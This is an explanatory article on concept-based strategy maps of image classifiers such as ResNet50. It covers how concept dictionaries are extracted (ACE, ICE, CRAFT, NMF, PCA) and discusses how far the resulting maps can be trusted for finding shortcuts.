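# Concept-based strategy maps of image classifiers: how they are built and how far they can be trusted

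## What a class-level strategy map is and what it is built from

A strategy map is a two-dimensional plot of the images that an image classifier assigns to one class. Each point is an image, and points lie close together when the same visual patterns, called concepts, raised their images' scores for the class. A point's colour marks the concept that contributed most to the score. People use these maps to learn what a classifier responds to when it labels a picture "espresso" or "zucchini", and especially to find shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not part of what the label means.

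*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the plot as a "strategic cluster graph". An early example shows the class "espresso" in a ResNet50, a widely used classifier. Its points fall into five coloured groups. The researchers describe the largest group as depending on the coffee itself, and the others as depending on the cup's handle, latte art, foam and bubbles, and see-through cups that hold a dark, foamy drink. Their map for "zucchini" has groups for sliced zucchini, the spotted skin, and zucchini in a vegetable garden. In the garden group, the classifier may be relying partly on the surroundings.

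The computation behind the espresso map produces only directions in a space of numbers, and people supplied the words after looking at example pictures. It is therefore partly a human interpretation that the network has five routes to the answer "espresso", that most photographs take the coffee route, and that for some the cup handle matters most. Fel, Boutin and colleagues write that the strategies "appear to be" these. A "strategy" here is a recurring pattern in the concepts that contribute most to the score, and the word doesn't imply that the network plans. The handle would be a poor reason to answer "espresso", since teacups have handles too. The LENS Project, a website where the same researchers publish results for each of the 1,000 classes the network distinguishes, labels the handle "a bias".

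### From pixels to a class score

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet50. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and passes it through about fifty layers. Near the end, it has a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. It averages over the 49 positions to get one list of 2,048 numbers for the whole image. This list is the image's activation at the penultimate layer, the last layer before the class scores. The final layer uses it to compute 1,000 logits, one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The classes come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1.28 million training images.

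To study an activation, researchers cut the classifier in two. Everything up to the chosen layer is h, which turns an image x into an activation a = h(x). Everything after it is g, which turns the activation into class scores, so the whole classifier computes g(h(x)). The cut can go anywhere in the network. At the penultimate layer g is as simple as it can be, because each logit y is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant:

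y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₂₀₄₈w₂₀₄₈ + b

Each class has its own weights w and constant b, which stay fixed after training. Only the activation a changes from image to image. Suppose a network's activations had three entries instead of 2,048. If an image has the activation (2, 0, 5), and the class "espresso" has the weights (1, −3, 0.4) and the constant −1, the espresso logit is 2 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 3. The three entries contribute exactly 2, 0 and 2. But a single entry of a real activation seldom means anything to a person, so a complete list of contributions would explain very little.

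### What a heatmap leaves out

The older and still common way to explain a prediction is a heatmap of important pixels. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much the logit would change if that pixel changed slightly. This shows where the important pixels are, but not which feature there affected the prediction. For example, a bright patch on the rim of an espresso cup could be due to the foam, the porcelain or the curve of the edge.

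*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a ResNet50 that classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. A heatmap of the picture didn't show why. Concept analysis singled out two patterns, which the researchers read as dirt, common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people wear when they clear snow from a driveway. This account of the error is far more useful than the heatmap, though "ski pants" is the researchers' interpretation of a group of example crops.

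Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how much people learn from heatmaps. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that stayed accurate must have used the image rather than the caption, so this test showed approximately how important each had been. The researchers showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 online workers and asked them how important the image and the caption had been. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who were wrong were about as likely to be very confident as those who were right.

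This was an artificial task with two kinds of heatmap, so it does not show that heatmaps are useless. Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that, in tests with users, heatmaps were enough to reveal biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. Even better heatmaps would each cover only a single image, and as Kim and colleagues point out, anyone who wants to know about a whole class has to go through many of them and generalise by eye.

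### How concepts entered

Kim and colleagues proposed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method for directly testing whether a concept matters to a class. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through h, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The analyst then takes the vector v that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points from "not striped" towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the zebra logit would rise if the activation moved slightly along v.

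Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. In two standard networks, the remaining concepts included unsurprising ones, such as stripes for zebras and red for fire engines, but the concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", which was less expected. Thirty pictures per concept were enough for them to find that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

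TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought to test. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* and proposed a method called ACE to get around it. ACE cuts the images of a class into segments and clusters the segments by their activations, treating each cluster as a concept. An analyst choosing concepts for the class "basketball" might well have left out the players' jerseys, but ACE ranked them above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48 of them.

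Later methods keep the aim and change the mathematics. They treat a concept as a vector in activation space and look for a small set of such vectors from which they can rebuild the activations of a whole class. In the invented network above, suppose the vector (1, 0, 0.5) stands for foam and (0, 0, 2) for black coffee. Two parts of each add up to (2, 0, 5), the activation of the example image, so its concept coefficients are 2 and 2. With the same weights as before, foam contributes 2.4 to the logit and coffee 1.6, and with the constant of −1 the total is again 3. The contributions now belong to things that have names. For many images at once, researchers stack the activations into a matrix A, with one row per image, and write

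A ≈ UVᵀ

where V is the concept dictionary, holding one concept vector per column, and U holds the coefficients, one row per image. With real activations the two sides differ. The part that the dictionary fails to rebuild is the residual, and it too has a share in the logit.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of factorisation as ICE, which can turn the concepts back into a prediction and so measure what the factorisation lost. CRAFT, from Fel, Picard and colleagues, factorises the activations of image crops and adds a heatmap showing where each concept appears in an image. The CRAFT paper swaps the letters g and h. Fel, Boutin and colleagues then showed that ACE, ICE and CRAFT all solve the same problem, rebuilding A from U and V, under different constraints. They also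 scored the importance of concepts for single images as well as for whole classes, and a strategy map arranges these scores.

Later work has kept this view. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) repeats that the extraction methods "only differ in their constraints", and *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) builds a new classifier on concepts that it extracts as CRAFT does. The tools have changed more than the theory, and many researchers now learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each activation from a few concepts in a large set. The Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull* uses a 2025 variant that keeps every concept vector within the range of real activations for stability.

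LENS remains the easiest place to look at results. For each ImageNet class, it shows the ten most important concepts, each with a synthetic picture that strongly expresses the concept and a set of crops from real photographs. An importance of 30% means that the concept contributes 30% of the summed logits of all images the network assigned to the class. The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *LENS* page, which presents the 2023 site to the public, suggests browsing it for shortcuts. As an example, the page attributes many "bee" predictions to the flowers in the picture rather than the insect. These results describe one ResNet50, and another network trained on the same photographs might rely on different concepts.

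### The procedure, and three questions about its result

With the espresso map as the example, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the images. The LENS Project's *LENS Method* page specifies ImageNet pictures that the network predicts to be espresso, whatever their label, so the map includes the network's mistakes.
2. Choose the layer at which to cut the classifier into h and g. Fel, Boutin and colleagues use the penultimate layer.
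3. Compute the activations A and extract the dictionary V and the coefficients U from them.
4. For every image, score how much each concept contributes to the espresso logit.
5. Display each concept through the crops that express it most, and give it a name.
6. Draw the map. An algorithm called UMAP squeezes each image's list of importance scores into two coordinates while trying to keep similar lists together, and each point takes the colour of its most important concept.

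Because the last step uses importance scores, neighbouring points on the map are images that the classifier scored for similar reasons, though their overall activations may differ considerably. A tidy map is not evidence that any of the earlier steps is sound.

The scores describe the logit that g computes from the rebuilt activation. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that this may differ from the logit of the original. If the residual contains much of what made the network answer "espresso", the map accurately describes a computation that the network did not perform. Zhang and colleagues found that classifying from rebuilt activations reduced accuracy by 2 to 5% when they used 30 or more concepts. That average loss is modest, but it does not guarantee that the concepts preserve the decision for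 a particular photograph.

A method may extract different concepts when it is run on different images of the same class. Fel, Boutin and colleagues tested this by extracting concepts repeatedly from different subsets of a class's images and comparing the vectors. Clustering and the factorisation used in CRAFT gave fairly consistent concepts. Principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the activations vary most, rebuilt the activations best, but its concepts were less consistent. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) treats this as a question of identifiability, meaning whether the data determine a single set of concepts. It proves general results but leaves open what happens when the assumed model of the data is wrong, as it probably is for photographs.

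A concept's importance score doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the thing the concept is named after. The scores are meant to identify patterns that are present in the activations but don't affect the answer. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of grass, which may help to rebuild the activation of a St Bernard photograph while contributing little to the logit for "St Bernard". But a concept that does affect the answer can still have the wrong name. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe extracted concepts in one word, on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym of it, so the wording depends partly on who is looking. Even if everyone called a direction "handle", it might respond to white porcelain or to a curved edge against a dark table. In the bee example, LENS can show that a direction whose best crops contain flowers contributes to the "bee"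 logit, but establishing that the flowers produce the answer requires testing the network on flowers without the bee.

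## Choosing the images, the crops and the layer

Before extracting concepts, an analyst has to decide which images to use, how to cut them into parts and which layer's activations to read. Different choices can produce different concepts for the same network and class.

### Which images

"The espresso images" can mean the photographs that people labelled "espresso" or the photographs that the network calls "espresso". Suppose a collection has 1,300 photographs with that label. The network recognises 1,000 of them and misses 300, and it also answers "espresso" for 200 photographs of other things. The analyst can then choose between these sets:

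| Set of images | 1,000 recognised | 300 missed | 200 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "espresso" | included | included | left out |
| Predicted "espresso" | included | left out | included |
| Correctly classified | included | left out | left out |

ACE chooses the images for a class by their labels. Ghorbani and colleagues drew 50 random training images for each class and found that these contained enough examples of each concept. CRAFT and LENS choose images by the network's predictions. Fel, Picard and colleagues argue that the aim is to understand the network rather than the people who labelled the data, and that someone who keeps only correctly classified images may overlook biases and failures. For example, the map that Fel, Boutin and colleagues drew for "lemon" includes an orange, which the network apparently took for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof shaped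 like a lemon wedge. A map of correct predictions would contain neither. Every concept on it would also have a reliability of 100%, but only because the analyst had removed all the errors.

Selecting images by predicted class leaves out the 300 photographs the network missed. If the network recognised espresso only in white cups, the map would be full of white cups, with no sign that dark ones were missing. Once a dictionary exists, an analyst can partly remedy this by computing concept coefficients for the missed images and checking which of the usual concepts are weak in them. But a dictionary built without those images may reconstruct their activations poorly, so the residual needs checking too.

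It also matters whether the network trained on the images. The CRAFT paper extracts its concepts from ImageNet's training set, and networks usually make fewer mistakes on images they trained on than on new ones. A map built from training images will therefore tend to understate the false alarms the network would produce in use.

### How to cut the images into parts

A photograph of an espresso usually shows coffee, a cup and a table, and by the penultimate layer the network has averaged them into one list of numbers. Cutting the photograph into crops gives the extraction method examples that each show mainly one thing.

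ACE cuts images along visible boundaries using SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into segments called superpixels. It runs SLIC at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, to capture objects, parts and textures. Because the network needs a full rectangle of pixels, Ghorbani and colleagues fill the space around each irregular segment with a uniform grey, which this network receives as zero. They then resize the result to the standard input size without preserving its proportions. Resizing can help group similar segments of different sizes. For example, ACE put two car windows in the same concept although one was twice as big as the other. Ghorbani and colleagues say the method works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportion.

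The grey filling is a problem because photographs rarely show an object on a plain background. The activation may partly reflect the outline of the cut-out, and two segments may be grouped into the same concept because their silhouettes are alike. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) describes two further distortions from factory inspection. Superpixel borders follow edges, so when the feature of interest is itself an edge, such as a crack, the segment loses the surroundings that make it recognisable. Resizing changes the apparent size of things. This matters because in a metal part a hole of one size may be normal while a larger or smaller one is a defect.

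SPACE avoids both distortions by cutting each image into a grid of equal squares. It keeps the 10% of squares that a heatmap marks as most important and repeats each one, without resizing it, until it fills the input. Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared SPACE with ACE on photographs of concrete, using a network that distinguished cracked from uncracked surfaces with 99.9% accuracy. Cracks were the only notable feature in these photographs, so a reliable method should rate them as important. In two example runs, SPACE extracted a single concept, cracks, with the highest possible TCAV score of 1.0. In three runs of ACE, about half the concepts scored 0, including most of those that contained cracks, and none scored above 0.61.

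In a second case, from a real production line, the network separated good metal castings from defective ones with perfect test accuracy. The defects were mostly pinholes, tiny pores in the metal. SPACE found pinholes among the two most important concepts in both of its runs, but it also found a yellow line along an edge and letters on the back of the part. A domain expert explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, so the line and letters also distinguished them from good parts. ACE found the yellow line but no concept specific to pinholes, so someone relying on it would have concluded that the network used only features of the mould and not the defects themselves.

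These comparisons don't isolate the effect of how the images are cut, because SPACE also uses a different clustering algorithm, discards unimportant squares in advance and builds its random comparison images differently. The researchers also judged by eye whether a concept matched the defect. Cutting an image into squares creates breaks at the borders that the original did not have. Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against the method where such breaks resemble real features of the data, and warn that squares smaller than the features give poor results.

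CRAFT takes random rectangular crops and enlarges them to the input size, which leaves no empty area to fill. This suits the many modern networks that were trained on crops to make them less sensitive to framing, because the enlarged crops resemble their training images. It suits a factory network trained on whole parts at a fixed distance less well, because enlarging a crop changes the scale, just as ACE's resizing does. Crops also tend to include more of an object's surroundings than segments do. A crop of a cup handle usually includes some table, and if handles and tables nearly always appear together, CRAFT may combine them into one concept.

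Some methods leave the image whole and divide the activations instead, so the network processes only real photographs. ICE factorises the 49 lists of numbers, one per position, that a ResNet50 produces before its final averaging, and *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) clusters such lists. Because the penultimate activation is the average of the 49 lists, averaging their 49 sets of coefficients gives one set for the whole image.

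The drawback is that the list for one position also reflects neighbouring positions, because each layer mixes information between them. To avoid this, *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) returns to isolated segments and sets everything outside the segment to zero, but this brings back the problem of artificial backgrounds. Fel, Picard and colleagues also object that ICE may treat grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as two concepts. CRAFT averages over positions before factorising, so its concepts do not depend on location.

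Better segmentation has not settled how to choose the crops. HU-MCD takes its regions from SAM, a powerful general-purpose segmentation network, and clusters their features. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), it identifies object parts and backgrounds but does poorly on textures, colours and subtypes of objects. This is a serious gap for strategy maps, since lemon peel and the spotted skin of a zucchini are both textures.

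### Which layer

ACE, ICE and CRAFT all use activations from a late layer, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues noticed that nobody had justified this choice with measurements. They applied three concept extraction methods to the output of each of the four main blocks of a ResNet50 (B2 to B5), using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images per class. (ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so most of these were presumably crops.) They measured how well the concepts rebuilt the activations, how stable the concepts were when the data changed, and whether the rebuilt activations resembled real ones. Overall, the last block tended to do best. They also tested faithfulness by removing and adding concepts and measuring how the class score changed. Averaged over eight ways of scoring concept importance, faithfulness also improved towards the end of the network.

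Late layers have this advantage partly because only an average and a weighted sum remain after B5, so each concept adds to the logit independently of the others. An activation rebuilt at B2 still has to pass through three more blocks, where errors can grow and concepts can interact. Late layers are therefore a sensible choice for mapping contributions to the logit. But none of these scores measures whether a concept corresponds to one recognisable thing, and late layers have a weakness in that respect.

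To separate classes with a weighted sum, a network has to bring the images of each class together. In well-trained networks, the last-layer activations of training images with the same label can become almost identical, which researchers call neural collapse. Fel, Picard and colleagues attribute uninterpretable concepts to this merging. For example, foam and latte art might have separate directions in an earlier layer but share one in the last layer, where both count towards "espresso". If the collapse were complete, every espresso image would have the same concept coefficients and the strategy map would be a single point. The real map has five groups, so the last layer still keeps some differences between espresso images.

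Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, showed that the differences that survive within a class can be informative. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, merged the classes in pairs and trained a network on the five resulting labels. The activations within each merged class appeared to collapse, yet clustering them recovered the original ten classes. This is only partly reassuring for strategy maps, because most extraction methods minimise the squared error of the rebuilt activations. They therefore prioritise large differences between images and may leave small ones in the residual.

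Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier, and found that earlier layers were better at grouping textures and colours, and later ones at grouping objects. They chose a late layer called "mixed_8" as a compromise.

### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

CRAFT instead starts late and goes back only for concepts that are hard to interpret. Its recursion works like this:

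1. Extract concepts from the crops at a late layer. Each crop now has a coefficient for each concept.
2. Pick a concept whose example crops do not seem to belong together.
3. Keep the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that concept. Out of 10,000 crops, this leaves 1,000.
4. Pass these crops through the network again, but read their activations at an earlier layer.
5. Factorise the new activations. The resulting vectors are sub-concepts of the original concept, and the analyst can split them again in the same way.

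Fel, Picard and colleagues point out that ordinary concept extraction is already one step of this kind, because it takes images that the last layer has grouped into a class and divides them at the layer before it. In their worked example, they split one unclear concept of the class "parachute" into three.

The 10% cut-off is a convention that keeps a tenth of the crops whether the concept is common or rare, and the sub-concepts describe only the concept's strongest examples. The sub-concepts also belong to a different activation space from the original concept, so their contributions no longer add up to the logit by a simple weighted sum. An analyst can use them to understand a group on a strategy map, but would have to score them in some other way to put them on the map beside the late-layer concepts.

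Fel, Picard and colleagues tested whether splitting concepts into sub-concepts helps people. They recruited 37 laypeople and 36 machine-learning experts, the experts through an announcement at their own laboratory and company. In the first task, each participant saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that came from a different concept. Participants did this 15 times with concepts and 15 times with sub-concepts. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

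| | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| p-value of the difference | 0.18 | 0.043 |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Both groups did well above chance even with the unsplit concepts, so most of them were already fairly coherent. Splitting added about five percentage points, which could easily be due to chance for the experts. For the laypeople, the evidence that splitting helped is modest.

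The last row comes from a second task, in which participants saw a crop with its concept and sub-concept and chose which group it fitted better. They clearly preferred the sub-concept (p < 0.001 in both groups), but the task favours it. A crop will generally seem to fit better in a narrower group of similar crops, even if the split follows something trivial such as brightness. A fairer comparison would have included narrow groups made without the network, for example by sorting the crops by colour. The experiment supports the claim that sub-concepts are tighter groups, but it doesn't test whether the network treats them as distinct features.

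### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of patches and compute a vector, called a token, for each patch. This design changes how to choose the images, the crops and the layer.

CRAFT's factorisation requires non-negative activations. A ResNet50 meets this condition because its blocks end by setting negative numbers to zero, but a transformer's activations can be negative. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses variants of the factorisation that allow negative entries, along with sparse autoencoders.

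They also don't use crops, since the tokens already divide the image. DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, produces 14 by 14 tokens per image, or more than 250 million for one pass through ImageNet. They learn one large dictionary from all of these tokens, so the choice of images for a class matters only later, when the analyst scores the concepts for that class.

A token can carry information from anywhere in the image, much more so than a position in a ResNet50. Fel, Lubana and colleagues found a concept in DINOv2 that responds to barbers but not to their clients. A tight crop of either person might well lose the context that distinguishes them. Because a token can carry information from elsewhere in the image, a concept that is strong at a patch doesn't necessarily describe what is visible there.

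### What a published map has to state

Anyone who wants to check or reproduce a strategy map needs at least the following settings from this stage:

- the network, including which trained version of it
- the source of the images, whether the network trained on them, how many there were, and whether the analyst selected them by label or by prediction
- the way of cutting: the number and size of the crops or segments, how they were resized, and the colour of any filling
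- the layer, and whether the activations come from before or after averaging over positions
- for sub-concepts, the earlier layer and the cut-off for choosing crops

LENS provides some of these details, including the layer and the selection of images by prediction. Serre Lab's *LENS Project* page identifies the network as a ResNet50, but the project's method page doesn't give the number or size of the crops, or say whether the images come from the training set. The CRAFT paper isn't a safe source for the missing details, because its own ImageNet examples use ResNet50V2, a revised version of the network.

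## Extracting the concept dictionary from the activations

Once the analyst has chosen the images, crops and layer, the activations form a matrix A with one row per crop. For 16,000 crops and the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, A has 16,000 rows of 2,048 numbers. The analyst then finds a small dictionary V, and coefficients U for each row, that together reconstruct A as closely as possible.

### One problem with four constraints

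ACE, ICE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders all try to make the rebuilt matrix as close as possible to the real one:

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖²

The double bars with the square mean: subtract UVᵀ from A, square every entry of the difference and add up the squares. Without further conditions, this problem has endless solutions. For example, an analyst could replace two concept vectors with their sum and their difference, adjust the coefficients, and rebuild A exactly as well as before. What counts as a concept therefore depends on the constraint that each method adds. Fel, Boutin and colleagues set out four of them side by side:

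| Method | Constraint | What a concept vector is |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (in ACE) | each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | the average of a group of similar crops |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | the concept vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other | a direction in which the activations vary strongly |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF (in ICE and CRAFT) | neither U nor V contains negative numbers | an ingredient that can only be added |
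| Sparse autoencoder | a trained network, the encoder, computes U from A, and only a few coefficients per row differ from zero | one entry in a dictionary of which each crop uses a few |

A small invented example shows what the constraints do. Suppose that activations have three entries, and that the dictionary for a class holds the concept vectors v₁ = (2, 0, 1) and v₂ = (0, 2, 1). Three images then get these coefficients:

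| Image | Activation | Coefficients | Rebuilt activation | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 0) | (4, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 4, 3) | (0.17, 2.17) | (0.33, 4.33, 2.33) | (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67) |

Image 1 consists entirely of v₁, and image 2 is an equal mixture of the two concepts. Image 3 doesn't fit exactly, because the last entry in any mixture of v₁ and v₂ is half the sum of the other two. Its last entry would have to be 2, but it is 3. The best coefficients leave a residual spread over all three entries, with a length of 0.82, or 16% of the activation's length of 5.

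**K-means** assigns each image to a single concept, so it cannot describe image 2 as a mixture. If it sorts these three images into two clusters, its error is lowest when it groups images 1 and 2 and represents both by their average, (3, 1, 2). It then assigns image 2 to the same concept as image 1, even though image 2 contains as much of v₂ as of v₁. It would also assign a photograph that shows both foam and a cup handle to only one concept.

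**PCA** allows mixtures but could never return v₁ and v₂ as its concepts, because its directions must be at right angles to each other. v₁ and v₂ are not, since both have a positive last entry. In its usual form, PCA first subtracts the average activation. The main direction it then finds in the three images is roughly (1, −1, −0.25), which runs from image 3 towards image 1. This direction describes a contrast, "more of v₁ and less of v₂", which is hard to illustrate with example crops. Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that PCA may also miss a pattern that every image of the class shares, because it finds directions of variation. If all the dog pictures show a head, the head contributes little variation, however much the classifier depends on it.

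**NMF** can add concepts together but cannot subtract them. Suppose another image has the activation (4, 0, 0). Ordinary least squares would give it the coefficients (1.67, −0.33), subtracting some v₂ even though the activation contains none. The rebuilt activation would be (3.33, −0.67, 1.33), and a ResNet50 cannot produce the negative entry. With NMF's constraint that coefficients cannot be negative, the best coefficients are (1.6, 0) and the rebuilt activation is (3.2, 0, 1.6). The squared error rises from 2.67 to 3.2, but the image is described with one concept instead of two, and the network could in principle produce the rebuilt activation. The constraint also explains why many NMF coefficients are exactly zero, although the method does not explicitly require zeros.

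### ACE from images to clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. With 50 images per class and SLIC at its three resolutions, each class yields about 7,250 segments. ACE turns them into concepts as follows:

1. Record each segment's activation at the "mixed_8" layer of Inception-V3.
2. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with K-means. The algorithm assigns each segment to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats.
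3. In each cluster, keep the 40 segments nearest to the centre and remove the rest as outliers.
4. Discard clusters that come from too few images or have too few members.
5. Give each remaining cluster a TCAV score.

Step 4 keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100 regardless of origin. (These sizes must refer to the clusters before step 3, which leaves at most 40 segments in each.) The rule is meant to remove accidental groups. If one photograph of a police van contains a lot of grass, the grass segments resemble each other and form a cluster, but grass is not typical of police vans. Asphalt appears in nearly every picture of the class, so its cluster stays.

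Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two clustering algorithms that set the number of clusters automatically. One typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which then had to be merged. They got the best results with k-means followed by trimming.

The surviving clusters look very uniform to people. When 30 participants were shown six images at a time and asked to find the one that didn't belong, they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. This is partly because of trimming. Twenty-five clusters of at most 40 segments hold at most 1,000 segments, so ACE discards at least 86% of the original 7,250. Fel, Picard and colleagues give this loss of information as one reason for replacing the method. The loss is a particular problem for a strategy map, which has to include every image, even the unusual ones.

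The formula in the table above simplifies ACE by leaving out the trimming and treating the cluster centre as the concept vector. ACE itself gets its concept vectors by applying TCAV to the segments left after trimming.

### How NMF finds the dictionary

CRAFT and the espresso map both rely on NMF. Finding the best possible U and V together is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. If one of the two is fixed, however, finding the other is easy. Fel, Picard and colleagues therefore alternate:

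1. Start with a rough guess for V.
2. Hold V fixed and find, for every crop, the non-negative coefficients with the smallest squared error.
3. Hold U fixed and find the non-negative concept vectors with the smallest squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Steps 2 and 3 are both non-negative least-squares problems. These are convex, so the error surface has a single valley and an algorithm that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom. Neither step can increase the error.

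To see one round of this in the invented example, suppose the three images in the table are the whole data set and their coefficients came from step 2. The total squared error is 0.67, all of it from image 3. Step 3 changes v₁ to about (1.99, 0.02, 0.95) and v₂ to about (0, 1.87, 1.27). The last entry of v₂ grows to fit image 3 better, and the total squared error drops to 0.19. Without the constraint, the first entry of v₂ would have become −0.13.

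The alternation ends at a local minimum, a solution that neither step can improve. A different starting guess might have led to a better solution or just to different concepts.

Once V is fixed, any new image can get coefficients without a new factorisation. The analyst computes its activation a and runs step 2 alone:

minimise ‖a − uVᵀ‖² over all u with no negative entries

CRAFT learns the dictionary from crops, then uses it to fit the activations of each whole image. The calculation always returns an answer, even for an image that has nothing to do with the dictionary, and only a large residual would show that the fit is poor.

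Factorising the activations of an untrained network can also yield groups that a person might be tempted to name. Fel, Picard and colleagues ran CRAFT for the class "chain saw" on a network with random weights and still got concepts, which grouped the crops mainly by colour. These looked nothing like the concepts from the trained network, as one would hope.

The size of a coefficient also depends on the length of its concept vector. If v₁ were twice as long, its coefficients would be half as large and the rebuilt activations would be the same. So a coefficient of 2 for one concept and 1 for another doesn't mean that the image contains twice as much of the first, unless the vectors have equal lengths.

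### The 2023 comparison

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and NMF on the penultimate layers of EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. They used the same ten ImageNet classes and the same number of images as in their test of layers, and averaged the results over the classes. Each cell below gives the results for the three networks in that order.

| | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
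| Relative error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Out-of-distribution score (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |
| Distance between distributions (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |

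Relative error compares the size of the residual with the size of the activation. The out-of-distribution score measures how far a rebuilt activation lies from the nearest real one. The last row compares all the rebuilt activations, as a group, with all the real ones.

Sparsity is the share of coefficients that are zero. The paper's text defines it as the share that are not zero, but the table can't be using that definition, because K-means assigns exactly one concept to each crop and scores 0.95. That score implies a dictionary of about 20 concepts, since one nonzero coefficient in 20 leaves 95% at zero. With NMF on the ResNet50, 44% of the coefficients are zero, so a typical crop uses about eleven of the 20 concepts. The colour of a point on a strategy map therefore shows only the largest of many contributions.

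The researchers chose NMF as a compromise, and the ResNet50 results support that choice. NMF's error is only slightly above PCA's, 0.57 against 0.54, though someone who cared only about reconstruction would still choose PCA. NMF's rebuilt activations are as close to real ones as those of K-means, which stay close because each is an average of real activations. PCA uses every concept for every crop, its rebuilt activations are the furthest from real ones, and its concepts are less consistent when the data change. K-means has by far the largest error. However, NMF is not the sole best method in any row for this network, and PCA does better in the last row.

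Fel, Boutin and colleagues also justify choosing NMF by claiming that people understand its concepts better, and they cite earlier studies with human participants. In one of these, Fel, Picard and colleagues showed people explanations of a classifier that separates huskies from wolves and then asked them to predict its answers for new pictures. Over three test sessions, participants who had seen CRAFT's concepts were right 82 to 87% of the time, compared with 69 to 73% for those who had seen ACE's. But the two methods also differ in how they cut up the images and rank the concepts, so the improvement can't be attributed to NMF alone.

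The errors in the table are worryingly large. If relative error has its usual meaning, the length of the residual divided by the length of the activation, then the NMF residual for a ResNet50 is 0.57 times as long as the activation. In terms of squared length, about 32% of the activation is missing for ResNet50 (0.57² = 0.32) and 56% for MobileNetV2. By comparison, image 3 in the invented example, which didn't fit, has a relative error of only 0.16.

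A better algorithm would hardly reduce the error, because PCA achieves the smallest possible squared error for a given number of concepts, and its relative error is still 0.54. About 20 directions are too few to reproduce 2,048-dimensional activations accurately. How much the error matters depends on whether the missing part affects the class score.

### How many concepts

The analyst chooses the number of concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues used 25 in all their experiments, and ACE also starts with 25 clusters. Neither paper derives this number from the data, although some classes are surely more varied than others. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning ACE's settings separately for each class.

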